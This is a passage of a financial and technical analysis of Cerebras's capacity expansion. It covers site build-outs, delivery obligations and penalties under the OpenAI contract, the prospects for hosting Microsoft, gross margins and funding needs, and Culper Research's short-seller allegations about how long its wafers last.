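|---|---|
| Alabama | 40 MW in two phases, under development in May 2026 |
| Saskatchewan | Space in a 300 MW Bell Canada site |
| Manitoba | A data center that Cerebras was planning in March 2026 |
| Finland | A 165 MW data center |
| Canada, France and Norway | Openings expected in the months after November 2026 |
| São Paulo | A contract close to completion in November 2026 |

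CoreWeave, which rents GPUs to Microsoft, was expected to lease part of the Saskatchewan site, according to Baxtel (2026). Cerebras is therefore competing with Microsoft and its other suppliers for buildings.

Feldman argues that Cerebras can find space more easily than companies that train models, because inference doesn't need a single enormous site. This is reasonable, since the 23 CS-3s that hold a trillion-weight model draw about 0.6 megawatts, and even the first 15-megawatt phase in Alabama could hold about 25 copies. But building in many places means dealing with many landlords, power companies and construction schedules. Feldman said in August that Cerebras was still on a steep learning curve at the end of 2025.

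The CS-3 needs cold coolant, so some buildings with enough power cannot house it. Cerebras's Oklahoma City data center uses a 6,000-ton chiller plant, which can remove about 21 megawatts of heat.

ServerNews reports that more than 75% of the planned capacity will be outside the United States, where politics has made data centers harder to build. If the 700 megawatts open as planned, fewer than 175 will be in the country. Microsoft could use the European sites for European customers, who Feldman says have been asking for fast computing in Europe. Webull's *Cerebras Stock Sends Massive Expansion Signal at Paris Summit* reports that Cerebras aimed for 200 megawatts there by the end of 2027 and that part of it would probably serve OpenAI.

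The distant sites are less useful for American programmers. A message takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel from the eastern United States to Norway and back. An agent that makes 40 calls in a row would lose about four seconds to travel time, on top of 20 seconds generating text at 1,000 tokens per second. That delay is tolerable, but it offsets some of the speed the customer is paying for.

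### What Cerebras owes OpenAI

Cerebras's contract with OpenAI divides the capacity into tranches, each with its own delivery date, according to Cerebras's quarterly filing of November 2026. From 1 October 2026, OpenAI receives service credits for late tranches, which are deducted from its bill, unless the contract excuses the delay. After 90 days, cancellation rights apply to the late part.

Contracts usually excuse delays that the supplier couldn't control, so Feldman's explanation, an industry-wide shortage of land and power, might matter legally as well as to investors. Cerebras could owe little if a power company's late connection counts as an excuse. Otherwise, each month of delay makes the contract less profitable.

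About 5% of the total contract value may already be open to cancellation, according to ServerNews, though no one had canceled anything by November. If that share applies to a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, it amounts to about $1 billion, or 37 megawatts. OpenAI has reasons not to cancel, since it increased its purchases in the third quarter and doesn't have enough Cerebras capacity for a full launch of GPT-5.6's Ultrafast mode.

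A new customer would compete with OpenAI for the same buildings. When a site opens, Cerebras can reduce its penalties by giving the space to OpenAI, and could increase them by giving it to Microsoft. OpenAI is also Cerebras's largest customer and a lender to the company. Microsoft would probably get hosted capacity early only if it paid more, accepted a small amount or negotiated its own delivery dates and penalties. If Cerebras then delivered late, the penalties would return some of Microsoft's money, but Microsoft would still lack the computing.

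Cerebras should have room for a modest contract with Microsoft by the end of 2027. The detailed OpenAI schedule isn't public, but if its 750 megawatts arrived evenly from 2026 to 2028, Cerebras would have to supply 500 by then. That would leave 200 of the planned 700 megawatts for everyone else. A $1 billion contract at the rate OpenAI pays would need less than a fifth of that. Cerebras would need more sites to supply Microsoft with several hundred megawatts on this schedule.

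Cerebras could more plausibly host a few megawatts in early 2027. Two megawatts would run up to 80 CS-3s, enough for three copies of a trillion-weight model and some spares. That capacity could support a preview in Foundry and would produce the first revenue that Feldman has promised.

### If Microsoft supplies the buildings

Supplying the capacity looks easier if the machines go into Microsoft's data centers. Cerebras would still need to build and install them, but it wouldn't have to find a site or take space from OpenAI. Its manufacturing has apparently grown faster than its data center space, so Microsoft could be getting machines that Cerebras has nowhere else to put.

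Amazon has already chosen this arrangement, according to MarketBeat's transcript of the June earnings call, but its service won't open until about a year after the companies announced it.

Microsoft has been short of powered buildings too, so giving capacity to Cerebras would leave less for GPUs and Maia. But Microsoft adds 37 megawatts of capacity every three or four days. It could find a few suitable halls much more easily than Cerebras could, and the CS-4's more ordinary cooling needs would also make them easier to find.

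Whether Cerebras can deliver therefore depends on who provides space for the machines, a term neither company has disclosed. If Microsoft has the space, Cerebras could probably supply a substantial number of machines in 2027. If Cerebras has to provide it, Microsoft is likely to start small and wait until at least mid-2027 for much more.

### Money for the expansion

The shortage of buildings has already reduced Cerebras's profits. Dina (2026) reported in *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* that the company's shares fell 10% in June because of the shortage's effect on margins, even though revenue had nearly doubled. In the second quarter, Cerebras had so little space that it rented back some systems from its own cloud customers, which cut its gross margin by about five percentage points.

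| Period in 2026 | Core gross margin |
|---|---|
| First quarter | 46.5% |
| Second quarter | 40.6% |
| Third quarter | 41% |
| Fourth quarter (forecast) | 48% |

Cerebras expects its margins to improve when it can move customers into its own sites, and its long-term target is 60%. Its fourth-quarter forecast will be hard to meet because much of the revenue will come from hardware. If hardware earns a 41% margin, as it did in the first quarter, the cloud business will have to earn about 56%, up from 49% in that quarter.

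Under standard accounting rules, the third-quarter gross margin was 20%, below the 35.7% that analysts expected, according to 第一财经's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). Adding back the $36.4 million deduction for customer warrants and removing pass-through revenue, assuming it earns no profit, would raise the margin to about 34%, which explains most of the difference from the core figure. Cerebras still had an operating loss of about $224 million under standard rules after operating expenses of $266.2 million, although some of those expenses may not have required cash.

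Cerebras will also have to spend a lot of money on the expansion before it earns any from it. At $450,000 of parts per system, filling 700 megawatts would cost up to $12.6 billion with CS-3s, or about $5.9 billion with CS-4s if the parts for each wafer cost the same. Rent at the Alabama rate would add about $1.9 billion a year once all the sites were open. Converge Digest lists about $9.3 billion of funding so far: $6.4 billion from the stock market listing, $1 billion from an earlier share sale, the $1 billion loan from OpenAI and an $850 million credit facility.

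Cerebras doesn't need the whole amount at once, because the first sites will earn money while it builds the others. It will probably still need more funding, and the low share price makes selling stock expensive. Raising $1 billion would take 5.4 million new shares at the listing price of $185, but 10.2 million at the price just before the third-quarter results. If Microsoft bought the machines or paid in advance, Cerebras would have less to finance.

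Microsoft would also make Cerebras less dependent on OpenAI. In August, Cerebras reported six deals of more than $30 million each in the second quarter, and its newer customers include the design company Figma and the drugmaker GSK. Even if the six deals averaged $50 million, they would total only 1.5% of OpenAI's $20 billion. Cerebras expects OpenAI to remain an important part of its revenue in 2027 and specialist cloud companies to become significant customers too.

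Cerebras's dependence on OpenAI is a risk for Microsoft as a customer. If OpenAI cut its purchases or delayed its payments, Cerebras could have trouble paying for the sites and machines that other customers were waiting for. Microsoft knows OpenAI's finances better than most buyers do, but it can't control OpenAI's choice of supplier.

Meeting the forecast that revenue will triple puts a rough limit on how late Cerebras can add capacity. Revenue would have to reach about $2.85 billion in 2027. If hardware continued to bring in $175 million a quarter, the cloud business would have to earn the other $2.15 billion. At OpenAI's rate, that would require an average of 240 to 320 working megawatts over the year. The table assumes that Cerebras begins 2027 with 75 megawatts, is due to reach 600 by July and 700 by December, and earns money from each megawatt as soon as it opens.

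| When the sites open | Average working capacity in 2027 |
|---|---|
| On schedule | 490 MW |
| Three months late | 340 MW |
| Six months late | 210 MW |

Cerebras could therefore fall about three months behind schedule and still triple its revenue, but a six-month delay would probably be too long unless hardware sales made up the difference. Installation and testing would use up some of those three months. International Business Times also points out that the company needs far more computing capacity to fulfill its contracts.

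### Culper Research's allegation

New sites would help much less if the machines in them wore out early. On 28 October 2026, about two weeks before the third-quarter results, Culper Research published a report alleging that Cerebras's wafers last only 1.5 to 2.5 years in use. EconoTimes' *Culper Research Discloses Short Position in Cerebras Systems* (2026) reported the same day that Culper was short the stock. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price, so Culper profits if its report persuades other investors to sell.

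The shares fell 5.7% that day, to $112.56. By the close on 12 November they were down about 18% from their price before the report, although other worries about AI spending also affected the market. They regained most of that loss the next day, after the results.

Bronstein, Gewirtz & Grossman's *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Investigation* (2026) summarizes Culper's main points. Culper claims that Cerebras makes idle wafers perform useless "dummy operations" because they might crack if they cooled. The systems would then run near full power all the time and wear out sooner. Culper also claims that Feldman was wrong to describe a connector material as Cerebras's own invention, because another company sells it as a standard product. ServerNews' *Culper Research* (2026) traces Feldman's claim to a 2018 interview.

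The claim about dummy operations is at least physically plausible, because repeated heating and cooling stresses the connection between the wafer and its circuit board. Golden and colleagues also measured high idle power in a CS-3, as one would expect if the cores kept working, though a chip can draw a lot of power at rest for other reasons. Keeping the wafer at a steady temperature might also make it last longer by avoiding the stress of cooling, even if constant heat wore out the circuits faster.

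The connector's origin matters for judging Feldman's honesty, but we can infer very little from it about how long a wafer lasts, because a standard product can be reliable.

Culper's accounting argument is more relevant. Culper says that a longer assumed life for the machines in Cerebras's data centers inflated the company's gross margins in the first half of 2026. Cerebras assumed a life of 1.5 to 3 years in early drafts of its stock market filings and 3 to 5 years in the final version. A company spreads the cost of a machine over its assumed life, so a longer life reduces the cost it reports each year. For a $450,000 system, going from 2.25 years to four would reduce the annual cost from $200,000 to about $113,000.

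Cerebras may have had a good reason for the change. A machine's assumed life also depends on how soon it will become outdated, and the company could have learned that customers would keep using older systems. But the original range is close to the life Culper alleges, so Cerebras should give investors a better explanation of the change than it has so far.

Warranty terms give only slight support to either side. Levi & Korsinsky's *CBRS SHAREHOLDER INVESTIGATION* (2026) reports that Cerebras's 2024 draft filing described warranties of one to two years, and that the company's provision for warranty costs rose from about $538,000 in 2022 to $3.6 million in 2023. A growing company sets aside more for repairs because it has sold more machines. But a warranty of one to two years could end before a wafer failed at the age Culper suggests.

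Both law firms are looking for shareholders to represent, and their notices repeat Culper's allegations. They don't independently confirm them.

Cerebras apparently hasn't published a detailed reply. In June, four months before the report, Feldman said thermal expansion, power delivery and cooling were problems the company had "solved years ago." In August he said that reliable service had taken millions of system hours in production. That total is weak evidence about lifespan, because a thousand machines can accumulate a million hours in six weeks. In November he said low yields weren't the cause of weak hardware margins, but he was talking about manufacturing, not about wafers failing after years of use.

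No independent data on failures of Cerebras machines seems to be public. Cerebras launched the CS-3 in 2024 and has built most of its fleet since then, which means few of these systems can have run for more than two years. OpenAI has used Cerebras hardware in its service only since February 2026. Its decision to buy more shows it is satisfied with the speed and with reliability so far, but it can't yet have seen how its own machines age.

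A two-year life would raise the cost of parts for the trillion-weight model, run on 23 CS-3s with 23 users, from about $3.60 to $7.10 per million tokens. If Microsoft is renting the machines, Cerebras would bear that increase as their owner, at least until the contract came up for renewal.

Renting wouldn't protect Microsoft from interruptions. If one wafer in a group fails, the copy of the model running on that group stops until the operator replaces the wafer or switches to a spare. If wafers lasted two years on average and failed at different times, a group of 23 would lose one about every 32 days. Cerebras would have to keep spare systems at each site, which would use space and power it is already short of.
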